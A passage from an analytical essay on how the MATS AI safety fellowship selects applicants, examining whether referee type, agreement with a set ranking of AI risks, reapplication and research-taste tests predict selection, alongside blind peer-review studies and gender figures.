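| Drew interest from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
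| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. It then graded the rest, and this step removed far more people than the screen did. About three-quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, which involves experiments on AI systems. Their central score was 50% research skills, 35% technical skills and 15% soft skills. The top scorers could apply to individual streams, which held tests and interviews and then ranked the people they wanted.

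Of the 189 ranked applicants, 63 went on a waiting list, so being ranked did not guarantee an offer. The analysis uses ranking as its main outcome because the number of places limits offers but not rankings.

The central score already favoured people whose experience was close to the field. According to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the research score kept its full value if an applicant's experience directly matched the streams they wanted, but fell to 85% for adjacent experience and 60% for distant experience. Suppose Lena and Marek each get 3 for research skills before this adjustment, but her experience matches directly and his is distant. Her research adds 1.5 to her central score and his adds 0.9. That difference of 0.6 is nearly as large as the 0.68 difference in average score between empirical applicants who reached the streams and those who didn't.

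### Referees from AI safety organisations

Applicants could name up to two referees, and an AI tool sorted the referees by type of employer. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 49 (19.6%) of the 250 applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of all other applicants. The gap was smaller for every other type of referee.

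This comparison exaggerates the difference, because "everyone else" includes 412 people with no referee on file, and streams ranked only three of them. MATS collected references at the second stage, so many of the 412 had probably failed the opening screen or given up. Excluding them raises the share of the others who were ranked from 7.2% to 8.9%. Among applicants with referees, those with one from the field were therefore a little over twice as likely to be ranked as the rest, compared with nearly three times as likely when the 412 are included.

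Streams also ranked 11.3% of applicants with a referee from academic AI or machine learning, compared with 7.1% of those without. The analysis's table shows that they ranked 12.2% of applicants with a referee from a government or policy organisation and 8.3% of those without, although the text describes such referees as a negative sign. Applicants with a referee from "other industry" were the only group ranked less often than those without one, at 4.4% against 9.2%. The winter applicant whose referee was a manager at an insurance company would have been in that group.

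The analysis measures how well a sign separates ranked from unranked applicants with a figure called the AUC. Pick one ranked and one unranked applicant at random. The AUC is the chance that the ranked one has the higher score, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Among empirical applicants who reached the streams, having a referee from an AI safety organisation had an AUC of 0.568. For a yes-or-no sign, the AUC is

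0.5 + (share of ranked applicants with the sign − share of unranked applicants with it) ÷ 2

A value of 0.568 therefore means that ranked applicants were 13.6 percentage points more likely to have a referee from an AI safety organisation. Having such a referee is a weak sign overall because few applicants had one. In the whole pool, 140 of the 189 ranked applicants didn't, so lacking one did not rule an applicant out.

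The figures also can't separate the effect of having a referee from the effect of the work the applicant did with that referee. Someone who has spent six months at a safety organisation will usually leave with both a referee and relevant research. According to the introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Ryan Kidd on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, applicants in practice need some tangible research output to get into MATS. The analysis includes a regression under a heading about what referees add beyond other features, but its only features are the types and number of referees, so it doesn't compare applicants who had equally good research records.

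The sign also doesn't record what the referee wrote. MATS sends referees a form with its own questions, and stream reviewers see the answers. But a referee who wrote that Lena needed constant supervision would count the same in this analysis as one who wrote that she was the best fellow in years. The author still recommends making the sign more prominent to reviewers, as the lowest-effort indicator of whether somebody is "in the field". That would give applicants some credit for belonging to the field, whatever their referee thought of them.

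### Agreeing about which AI risks matter most

The application form asked people to rank a list of AI risks. Each applicant then got a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their ranking matched a set ordering. The analysis doesn't give the ordering or the formula, but one common method is to count the pairs of risks that the applicant ranked in the set order. Five risks make ten pairs, so an applicant who swapped only two neighbouring risks would have nine pairs in the set order and score 90.

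Applicants with higher scores were more likely to be ranked. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides applicants into fifths by their agreement with the set ordering. Streams ranked 3.8% of the lowest fifth, 5.3%, 8.4% and 10.5% of the next three, and 15.1% of the highest. But about 77 of the 188 ranked applicants who had a score came from the lowest three fifths.

A high score could mean that an applicant understands how AI might cause harm, or that they have read the same things as whoever wrote the ordering. Lena might have picked up the usual ordering over lunch without questioning it. Marek might rank a risk lower because he has found a flaw in the argument for it, and he would lose points as if he had guessed.

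Part of the relationship may also exist because MATS rejected people with low agreement scores at the opening screen, though the analysis doesn't make clear whether it did. The analysis attributes most of the effect to people with low scores dropping out before the streams see them. But the AUC falls only from 0.646 in the whole pool to 0.612 among later-stage empirical applicants, so most of the relationship remains when streams choose. The agreement score may also overlap with ability. When *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* added it to the central score, the AUC rose by 0.028, with a margin of error that included zero.

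Applicants also ticked which kinds of AI safety activity they had done, such as a course or a research programme. The number of kinds had almost no predictive value, with an AUC of 0.525. Experience could still matter, because the count treats a weekend course and a year in a research group as equal. The missing detail is hard to recover because the form gave applicants who ticked "research program" the follow-up questions about courses, and vice versa. The time since applicants first got involved was a somewhat better predictor, though only 1,235 gave a usable answer.

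| Sign | AUC, all applicants | AUC, later-stage empirical applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Central score | 0.82 (empirical only) | 0.68 |
| Agreement with the set ordering of risks | 0.646 | 0.612 |
| Years of involvement in AI safety | 0.597 | 0.573 |
| Referee from an AI safety organisation | 0.58 (calculated from the counts) | 0.568 |
| Number of kinds of past activity | 0.525 | 0.518 |

The central score's figure of 0.82 is partly circular, because a low score usually kept an applicant from reaching a stream that could rank them. Its later-stage figure can be compared more fairly with the other signs.

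### People who applied again

About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants therefore made up 46% of everyone ranked.

The table doesn't support the text's claims that returning applicants did better mainly because of their success at the earlier stages, and that the gap was much narrower among people who reached the streams. Among later-stage empirical applicants, streams ranked 25.9% of those returning and 14.6% of the others. The ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.8, but the gap grows from 9 to 11 percentage points. The two groups' average central scores were nearly the same at that point, at 2.51 and 2.44, so streams evidently preferred returning applicants for reasons the central score didn't capture.

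Returning applicants may have improved in ways the score didn't measure, for instance by gaining research experience close to a mentor's interests. They may also know which streams suit them, or have written to mentors in the meantime. A mentor who nearly chose Marek last year would remember him and know something about how he thinks, so the mentor would be less uncertain about his second application than about his first.

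Reapplicants are also a self-selected group. An applicant who reached the final interview has more reason to try again than one who failed the opening screen, and someone with savings can more easily spare the time. The form recorded only whether people had applied before, not when or how far they got, so the analysis can't separate the effects of improvement, persistence and being remembered.

### Trainees who got in by another way

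One MATS mentor runs a separate selection process and a training programme. In summer 2026, 23 of that mentor's trainees also went through the main application. Nine passed the central scoring, and streams ranked five of them (56%). Streams also ranked eight of the 14 who failed it (57%), mostly through the mentor's separate process.

*Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares these results with those of 892 other empirical applicants who failed the central score, none of whom were ranked. That is weak evidence about their ability, because failing the central score normally kept applicants from reaching the streams, and only 11 of the 892 drew interest from one. A better comparison in the same table is the 118 applicants whom MATS let through to other streams, despite low central scores, because a language model rated them a good fit for a particular stream. Their scores averaged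 2.25, slightly above the 14 trainees' 2.12, and streams ranked 11% of them. Bypassing the central score therefore explains some of the trainees' success, but probably not most of it.

One possible explanation is that the mentor had much better evidence than the central score. Weeks of training would show how someone responds to a failed experiment, which a language model grading a form can't see. The trainees' results fit this explanation, because those who failed the central score did as well as those who passed. But with groups of only 14 and nine, the true rates could easily differ widely.

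The other reading is that the mentor favoured the trainees. The mentor had put time into them, probably liked some of them, and may have held them to a lower standard than strangers. Training also prepares people for that mentor's style of research, so the trainees could have been the best choice for that stream without being better researchers in general. To tell these readings apart, MATS would need someone outside the stream to judge the trainees' later work without knowing how they got in, which the analysis does not include.

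Under both readings, Marek's application would usually have ended at that stage if he had exactly the same central score as a trainee but nobody had trained him.

### Which route each finding fits

Unequal access, unequal information and credit for belonging can all produce the same ranking rates. The table groups the selection results by which of these would most naturally explain them.

| Finding | Most natural route | What else could explain it |
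|---|---|---|
| Streams more often ranked people with a referee from an AI safety organisation | Information or belonging | Better research records; people without referees dropped out early |
| Agreement with the set ordering of risks went with ranking | Belonging | Better understanding of AI risk; possible use in the opening screen |
| The number of kinds of past activity made little difference | None | The count ignores how serious each activity was |
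| Streams preferred returning applicants whose central scores were similar to others' | Information | Improvement; stronger applicants being likelier to reapply |
| Streams ranked trainees who had failed the central score | Access, with information or belonging | Training in one mentor's methods; only 14 people |

The data show the role of access most clearly in the trainees' case. They can show little about it elsewhere, because people who never heard of MATS aren't among the 2,203 applicants. The reports on the summer 2026 process don't compare applicants by where they live, so they also don't show whether moving to Berkeley helps.

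MATS could use forms it already holds to test whether references from people in the field count because of the information they contain or because they show that the applicant belongs. If the information matters, a lukewarm reference from someone in the field should hurt an applicant more than one from someone outside it. Even a lukewarm reference from the field should help if streams are giving credit for belonging. Bramoullé and Huremović used a similar difference to distinguish favours from information in promotions in Spain.

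### Whether the same signs predicted good work

MATS has both referee types and mentors' ratings for only one cohort, winter 2026. In *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, the 32 fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation had an average mentor rating of 7.65 out of 10, 0.33 points higher than the other 54. The report gives no margin of error for this difference. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* puts the middle half of that cohort's ratings between 6.75 and 8.25, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 if the ratings follow a bell curve. The true difference could then plausibly be from about −0.2 to +0.8 points.

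Taken at face value, the difference fits unequal information better than credit for belonging. Selectors who hold insiders to a lower standard should end up with weaker insiders, but fellows with such a referee were rated slightly higher. But the ratings aren't neutral on this point. Each averages four marks, for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, and fellows who already know the field have an obvious advantage on the last two. If fellows with such a referee scored about 0.7 points higher on those two and the same on the others, their average would be 0.33 points higher. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* also found that mentors tended to mark each fellow high or low on all four together. The person giving the marks had often chosen the fellow.

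The results for other types of referee are hard to interpret. Fellows with a referee from academic AI or machine learning were rated 0.49 points lower than the rest, although streams favoured applicants with such referees the following summer. The nine fellows with a referee from another science or engineering department were rated highest, at 7.90. Marek's professor might be that kind of referee, but nine fellows are far too few to base a policy on.

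The author then tested whether having an AI safety referee helped predict mentors' ratings beyond the central review scores that MATS used for the winter cohort. Among 59 fellows, those scores alone explained 18.3% of the variation in the ratings, and adding the referee left the figure at 18.3%. Where a referee works may not help predict how good a fellow will be. It may also reflect something reviewers had already counted, since one of their scores was for AI safety motivation and a candidate from the field could easily do well on it. In that case, making the referee more prominent would lead reviewers to count the same evidence twice.

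All the application features together predicted ratings only moderately. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that they explained 8% of the variation in winter 2025, 34% in summer 2025 and 26% in winter 2026. (The paper's text says the figure was below 25% in every cohort, which contradicts its own table.) The two higher figures are probably too high. With at least seven features and only 55 fellows, as in winter 2026, random numbers would explain about 13% of the variation on average. Assuming the earliest cohort had three features and the others seven, the standard correction for this lowers the three figures to roughly 2%, 26% and 15%.

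The unexplained variation in fellows' ratings isn't all due to poor selection, because ratings also depend on the project, how well the fellow gets on with the mentor and how generously the mentor marks. The regressions include only people who had already got in, so they can't show how well selection separates strong applicants from hopeless ones (range restriction again). But they give selectors little reason to be confident when choosing between two good applicants. If Lena narrowly beats Marek on paper, the mentor has learned very little about which would do better work.

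The analysis has no ratings for the summer 2026 cohort, so it can't show whether people who agreed with the set ordering of risks, or who had applied before, made better fellows. That programme was due to end in August, so MATS should now be able to find out.

### What alumni think they gained

In a survey in the third quarter of 2025, alumni reported how MATS had helped them. According to the analysis, 32 named an increase in research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 one-to-one support from MATS staff. The text describes skills as less important than connections and credentials, but skill is the most common single answer in the table. The answers about résumés, connections and references total 75, though some alumni may have given more than one of them.

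The answers fit the idea that getting one position helps people get the next. A mentor's reference gives an employer information, and connections give a fellow access to people who are hiring. Listing the fellowship on a résumé could do either, or could simply mark the person as part of the field. This help may still be deserved, since a fellow can earn an excellent reference by doing excellent work.

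Only 123 alumni answered, and those who had done well and stayed in touch were probably more likely to reply. Respondents were also guessing at causes. A fellow who got a job at their mentor's organisation may credit the reference, even if the mentor would have hired them for the research alone. The survey didn't include applicants MATS rejected, some of whom found jobs in the field without a mentor's reference.

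## Whether judgements of research taste partly measure insider status

When selectors praise a candidate's research taste, they may partly be responding to how well they know the candidate. More precisely, the claim is that when two people have equally good taste, selectors rate the better-connected one higher. The claim would be wrong if insiders kept the same advantage over outsiders when selectors couldn't tell whose work they were judging.

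Judgements of research taste could partly measure insider status even if insiders have better taste on average. Spending time near good researchers probably improves people's taste, and it also brings them contacts. In 2023, MATS asked its fellows, then called scholars, how much better they had become at iterating on a research direction. They gave an average of 7.0 out of 10, and the typical scholar reported making 4.5 professional connections. These are self-reports, but they show why comparing how judges rate insiders and outsiders isn't enough to test the claim. If judges rate Lena higher, she may have learned more, or the judges may simply know her.

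Taste, as MATS defines it, also includes some knowledge of the field. In its retrospective on winter 2023–24, MATS described taste as good judgement about research direction and strategy, including when to abandon a line of work and how to weigh risks, such as the risk that a project will make AI more capable. A physicist who had never considered that risk would lack part of taste in this sense, so a mentor could mark them down for it without favouring insiders. Marking them down for not knowing the usual name for the risk would favour insiders.

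### How often experienced researchers agree

If experts can recognise good taste, they should tend to prefer the same research proposals when they judge them separately. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton collected judgements of this kind to build a benchmark for AI models. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program. They then used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have led to those proposals and to write 135 new ones, three for each of 45 questions.

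Ten researchers from MATS or Constellation, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each set independently and recorded their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. No proposal had a human author, so nobody's reputation could affect the result.

On their first scores, researchers preferred the same proposal as someone in the other pair only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgements made with strong confidence. Both the discussion and the restriction to confident judgements seem to have been necessary. Agreement across all judgements after discussion was 49%, and averaging two partners' first scores didn't raise agreement either. But the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so the true figure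 could plausibly be from about 57% to 79%.

The benchmark itself consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and that researcher's preference became the label. Other researchers' scores matched 77% of the labels in the 85 pairs without ties. Baig and colleagues call this the estimated accuracy of experienced researchers, but it measures agreement with another researcher, since nobody carried out the projects to see which was better. (The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60%, and the others did no better than chance.)

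Two features of the benchmark limit what the 77% shows. Its cases are clear-cut, whereas a mentor choosing the last fellow for a stream usually faces a close one. Also, three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38 of those.

The recorded discussions help to explain why agreement was so low. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings.
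- In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently.
- In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.
- In 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work.

Misreadings are noise, and a conversation can fix them. Knowing earlier work is a real advantage that insiders are more likely to have. Community membership could matter most in weighing importance against tractability, because people who work together may come to share priorities that an equally thoughtful outsider doesn't have.

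Low agreement also means that reputation can matter a lot. If two experts can barely tell from written proposals which idea is better, they have good reason to look at who wrote them. Baig and colleagues also describe an informal trial in which they entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection meeting for the Anthropic Fellows Program. The selectors, who didn't know that a model had written them, ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last. The team had picked the two from a batch of 40 and tidied their style, so the proposals reflected some human taste, but the selectors evidently couldn't tell how much from the text.

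### What agreement within one community can show

Disagreement limits how accurate judges can be. When two judges disagree about which of two proposals is better, one of them is wrong. If they disagree about 47% of pairs, as the researchers did at first, they must be wrong at least 23.5% of the time on average.

Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right. Suppose two judges each pick the better proposal 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They are both right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Now suppose one proposal in each pair is on a fashionable topic, fashion is unrelated to value, and each judge independently picks the fashionable proposal 80% of the time. They still agree on 68% of pairs, but each is right only half the time.

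All ten researchers came from two closely linked organisations, so the agreement between them could have either explanation. The instructions also encouraged them to think alike by asking them to score proposals as mentors in the Anthropic Fellows Program would. The scale referred to positions in the field, with a 5 meaning an idea at the level of one of those mentors and a 3 meaning something a MATS scholar might suggest over lunch. This made sense for a benchmark meant to predict what such researchers want, but a good idea that no mentor or scholar would be likely to have is hard to place on that scale.

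A comparison with outsiders would help to show whether the MATS and Constellation researchers agree because of shared knowledge or because of fashion within their community. Ten machine-learning researchers with no ties to AI safety could read the relevant earlier work and then score the same proposals. If they agreed with the MATS and Constellation researchers about as often as those researchers agreed with one another, fashion would be an unlikely explanation.

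Other evidence suggests that some agreement between reviewers comes from knowing whose work they are reading. Information Matters' *Does Double-blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* reports that reviewers' ratings of the same paper varied more when the authors' names were hidden, apparently because the names had given reviewers a shared basis for their ratings. If a fellowship's mentors all like the same applicant, their agreement could also come partly from knowing who the applicant is.

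Experts can also do badly on questions that have a right answer. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) asked 25 experts in natural language processing to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. A language model trained for the task, with a tool for finding papers, got 64.4% right and beat the experts by a large margin. The task tests only part of research taste, because a method can score well on a benchmark that wasn't worth improving. But the result shows that experience in a field doesn't guarantee good predictions about its experiments.

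### A taste test that doesn't require knowing the field

The research taste test that MATS offered its streams for summer 2026 used a made-up scenario about nanobots, so an applicant could do well without having read LessWrong or met anyone in Berkeley. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, part of the same unsigned analysis as the referee figures, compares the results of 393 test-takers with the streams' decisions.

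| Result on the test | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 12% |

The test score predicted who was ranked with an AUC of 0.634, about the same as the central score's 0.624 among the same people. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03). The central score favours people with experience in the field, so the test may have picked up ability that the central score missed. Using both scores together raised the AUC to 0.669, but the margin of error MATS gives for the increase just includes zero.

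The figures don't establish that MATS has found a measure of taste that doesn't depend on connections. Streams chose whether to use the test, and they seem to have seen the results. The flagged applicants averaged 64.2 on the test, almost the same as the top group's 64.4, yet streams ranked only three of the 24. If streams took the scores into account, people with high scores would be ranked more often even if the test measured nothing. A meaningless test would also have almost no correlation with the central score.

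To find out whether the test measures research taste, MATS would have to compare fellows' test results with their later work, and it doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

MATS could check the claim about insiders using records it already has. It could compare applicants with the same test result and similar research experience, and see whether streams more often ranked those with a referee from an AI safety organisation. If so, streams would be giving connected people an advantage that neither their experience nor their measured taste explained. This wouldn't be conclusive, because the test may be a poor measure of taste.

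### Why mentors' ratings are a poor check

Most programmes would check a taste test against mentors' ratings of admitted fellows. Two problems make this check unreliable, and they tend to push the results in opposite directions.

The first, criterion contamination, occurs when the thing being tested also influences the measure of success. Suppose a programme uses mentors' ratings to test whether insiders make better fellows, and mentors give higher ratings to fellows who talk like insiders. The programme will find that insiders do better, even if their research is no better than anyone else's.

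Half of each MATS rating comes from the marks for AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, which favour people who already know the field. Leaving those two out wouldn't necessarily remove this advantage, because people who score well on them also tend to score well on domain skill and research execution. MATS found that a single overall score accounted for between 60% and 69% of the variation in the four marks, depending on the cohort, compared with about 25% if the marks were unrelated. These figures imply that the marks typically correlated with each other at roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

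The MATS analysis calls this a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every mark. Part of the pattern could be real, since a fellow who cares about the mission may work harder and learn more. But if there is a halo effect, a mentor who enjoys discussing AI risk with Lena may also give her a higher mark for running experiments.

Mentors are also chosen on other people's judgements. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for a total of 223 scholars, while MATS expected to accept 80. Twelve advisers from safety organisations, AI companies, think tanks and funders rated the applicants from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more. It also took some who scored between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it thought its advisers might be biased. One person who came forward late got in because they were very prominent in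 the field.

Advisers select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select projects, a system MATS calls a "chain of trust". This is a reasonable way for staff to choose when they can't be experts in every branch of the field. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and they don't seem to have simply favoured their own subjects. Six advisers worked on AI control and six on interpretability, but MATS accepted 11 of 18 applicants in oversight and control and only 7 of 24 in interpretability.

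A mentor's rating of a fellow isn't an independent check on the system that chose the mentor. If the advisers shared a mistaken idea of good research, they would prefer mentors who agreed with it. Those mentors would choose like-minded fellows and rate them highly, and the programme would seem to be selecting well.

The other problem is range restriction, which can make a useful test look useless. MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, who are much more alike than the people who applied. Suppose a taste test has a correlation of 0.5 with later performance among all applicants, and a programme admits the 6% with the highest scores. Among those fellows the correlation would be only about 0.22, assuming that test scores and performance follow bell curves. With 60 fellows, the margin of error would be about 0.25, so the programme could easily find no correlation.

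MATS found that scores on CodeSignal, a standardised coding test, predicted admission in three cohorts, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings of the people admitted. Its analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Nearly everyone with a low score had already been turned down, which could hide a link between scores and ratings. Those admitted despite a low score probably had some other strength that earned them good ratings, which would hide the value of coding skill even further.

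The same will apply to the taste test. Even if the summer fellows' test scores are unrelated to their ratings, the test may still have been good at identifying weak applicants.

### What happens when reviewers see a name

Researchers have tested the effect of names more directly by showing reviewers the same work with and without the author's name. None of these experiments involved AI safety applicants, but paper reviewers, like those who select applicants, have to judge the quality of research without an objective measure.

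*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a computer science conference. Four people reviewed each paper. Two could see the authors' names and affiliations, and two couldn't. Seeing these details multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, by 1.58 for papers from top universities and by 2.10 for papers from top companies. If a paper had a 30% chance of a positive review without these details, showing them would raise that chance to about 41%, 40% and 47% respectively.

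Seeing authors' names also affected what reviewers chose to read. Before the conference assigned papers, reviewers said which ones interested them. Those who could see names asked for 22% fewer papers and favoured ones from top institutions. A mentor with 200 applications might choose in a similar way before reading any of them closely.

Tomkins and colleagues point out that these preferences complicate the main result because they influenced who reviewed which paper. A reviewer who could see authors' names might have asked for a paper because they admired the author's earlier work, while one who couldn't might have asked for it because of its topic. Part of the difference in reviews could therefore come from differences between the reviewers.

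In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues avoided this problem by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher, wrote it and submitted it to a finance journal. The team invited 3,299 people to review it and chose at random which author's name, if any, each would see. Among reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author, 23% recommended rejection when the manuscript named only Smith, 48% when it named no one and 65% when it named only Inoua.

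So Smith's name helped the paper, and Inoua's name hurt it compared with no name. An applicant whom no selector has heard of might likewise do better anonymously. *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review*, a summary of the same experiment, reports that 38.5% of those who replied agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua. However, the experiment used only one paper, and the contrast between a Nobel laureate and a beginner is extreme. Lena, for example, is much less famous than Smith.

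Other experiments found much smaller effects. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts that differed only in the author's university and country. The labels made almost no difference, and the study ruled out an average effect larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. But the scientists knew their ratings had no consequences, and all of them had to read the abstract. Rebecca Blank's earlier experiment with 1,498 economics papers, which Tomkins and colleagues summarise, even found that foreign authors and people outside universities did better when reviewers could see who they were.

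These results are compatible if a university's name matters less than a person's. A mentor who remembers Lena's posts is responding to her as an individual, so her case is closer to the experiment with Smith and Inoua than to the one with university labels. Personal ties may matter too. *The present and future of peer review*, a review of the research, reports that decisions on manuscripts tend to be more positive when the reviewer and author share a scientific lineage, such as having trained under the same people. This is only an association, but it may be relevant here because many AI safety mentors and applicants have trained in the same few programmes.

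### When a reputation is good evidence

People who favour considering applicants' names can reply that reputation is informative. If a researcher has chosen good problems before, a mentor should expect her next proposal to be good too, and ignoring her record would waste evidence.

The formula for discounting noisy scores implies that a mentor should give an applicant's record more weight the less of their work the mentor has seen. Suppose two applicants, Lena and Marek, each submit a short proposal that scores 1.0, and such proposals have a reliability of 0.25. The mentor expects a level of 0.5 from Lena because of her record, and 0 from Marek because he is unknown. The best estimate is then 0.63 for Lena (0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.5) and 0.25 for Marek. If the mentor had seen enough of their work to reach a reliability of 0.8, and it still scored 1.0, the estimates would be 0.90 and 0.80.

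If Marek's taste is as good as Lena's, even this careful mentor underrates him. The defence explains why selectors would rate better-known people higher, but it doesn't rule out that they do.

The defence is also much weaker for a reputation that rests on hearsay than for a record the mentor has examined.

If reputations carry useful information, reviewers who see authors' names should make better predictions. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* tested this with 530 conference submissions. Reviewers who could see names gave higher ratings to work with more senior co-authors, but their ratings predicted eventual publication only about as well as those of reviewers who couldn't. Among accepted talks, neither set of ratings predicted how good the talk was, though this may be partly because accepted submissions had a narrower range of ratings.

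That result doesn't transfer directly to fellowships. A mentor has to predict what a person will do over several months, so past work is more relevant than it is to a conference reviewer, who judges finished work and should give little weight to the author's past. Selectors in AI safety may therefore have better reasons than conference reviewers to look at names, but they have much less evidence that doing so helps.

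### A study that could settle the question

A fellowship could test the claim by asking applicants to write a proposal on the same question. For each proposal, one randomly chosen judge would also see the applicant's name, CV and referees, and another would see only the proposal. The fellowship would then subtract the second judge's score from the first's. If connections raise ratings, the average difference should be higher for insiders than for outsiders.

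The study would need a little over 300 insiders and the same number of outsiders to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, if its judges agreed as little as those in TASTE did at first. Only 250 of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had a referee from an AI safety organisation, so the study would probably have to combine several cohorts or programmes.

Even with names hidden, Lena's proposal would mention "threat models", and in a small field a judge might recognise her ideas. An editor could rewrite half the proposals in plain language, which would also show how much the vocabulary affects scores. Judges could say whether they thought they knew who wrote each proposal.

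The study would also need a measure of success that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the applicants. Applicants could look at pairs of research ideas that someone had already tested and say which worked better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a set of 11,488 such pairs, labelled with results from 724 benchmark leaderboards, so material for such a test exists. These pairs don't show which questions are worth asking, so judges who didn't know the authors could also assess the applicants' research after three years, and other teams could try to repeat its main results. Citation counts would be a worse measure, because well-known people may attract more citations for equally good work.

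Finally, the researchers would have to follow rejected applicants as well as fellows. Otherwise range restriction would hide much of the scores' predictive power. But rejected applicants get less supervision and money, so if they did worse, that wouldn't show that the selectors were right to reject them. To deal with this, the programme could allocate some places by lottery among applicants close to the cut-off, then compare those who got in with those who didn't.

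If insiders lost their advantage when judges couldn't see names, and scores given with names predicted later work no better than scores given without them, selectors would have been giving people credit for being known. If scores given with names predicted later work better, selectors would have good reason to keep looking at names, although some outsiders with equally good taste would still lose places as a result.

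## Who is missed, and what a narrow intake does to the research

Missed talent means people who would have done good work in AI safety but never got the chance. They are hard to count. Some never heard of the field or never applied, so no programme has a record of them. Others applied unsuccessfully, and hardly anyone checks what they did next.

MATS received about 4,800 completed applications for its four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Only 567 of the summer 2026 applicants told MATS they had applied before. Some of the earlier applicants who didn't reapply had got in, and some probably found safety work elsewhere. The records don't show how many gave up, or how good those people were.

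A programme can still use its application records to tell whether few members of a group apply, or whether many apply but fail more often than other applicants. If it confuses the two problems, it might redesign its interviews when it needed to advertise somewhere else.

### Men and women at MATS

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares how many men and women "passed the mentors' bar", meaning roughly that mentors judged them good enough to take. It is part of the same unsigned analysis as the figures on referees.

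| Cohort | Men who applied | Men who passed | Women who applied | Women who passed | Women's share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 377 | 8.2% | 126 | 11.1% | 24% |
| Summer 2025 | 597 | 7.0% | 228 | 5.3% | 27% |
| Winter 2026 | 484 | 9.3% | 205 | 10.2% | 29% |
| Summer 2026 | 918 | 8.3% | 430 | 7.0% | 31% |

In summer 2026 men passed at a slightly higher rate, but the margins of error overlap widely (6.7 to 10.2% for men and 4.9 to 9.8% for women). Women passed at a higher rate in both winter cohorts. Over all four cohorts, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed, a difference that chance could easily produce.

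The shortage of women among applicants explains far more of the gap between men and women than anything that happened after they applied. If women had passed at the men's rate in summer 2026, about 36 would have passed instead of 30. If as many women as men had applied and 7.0% had passed, about 64 would have passed. The estimate of 64 assumes that the extra applicants would have been as strong as the women who did apply.

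The figures don't explain why fewer women applied. Women may be a minority of the people with relevant training, or they may hear about MATS less often, or expect to be unwelcome. Similar pass rates also don't prove that selection is fair. If women apply only when they have an unusually strong record, female applicants will be stronger than male applicants on average, and a fair process should pass them at a higher rate. The experiment by Boring and colleagues suggests this is possible, since people who didn't fit the stereotype for a task were more willing to apply when their details were hidden.

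MATS has no gender on record for more than a third of its summer 2026 applicants, and they may differ from the rest. The pass rate covers the whole process, so a disadvantage at one stage could offset an advantage at another. MATS also has figures on race, but the groups are small and many winter 2026 applicants have no race on record.

Gender is also a poor stand-in for connections. A woman with a referee at a Berkeley safety organisation and a woman with no contacts in the field count the same in this table, though their chances of being picked may be very different.

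### Country, discipline and career stage

Figures on country are even scarcer. The closest come from *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics. Of these, 47% were in North America and 44% in Europe, leaving about eight people in the rest of the world. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from people who had attended one conference, so these shares partly reflect who could travel to it. They don't show how many able people elsewhere tried to enter the field.

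MATS doesn't publish its applicants' disciplines either, but it does record which research tracks they chose. The table uses MATS's counts for summer 2026.

| Track | Applied | Ranked by a stream | Received an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 8.7% | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 10.9% | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
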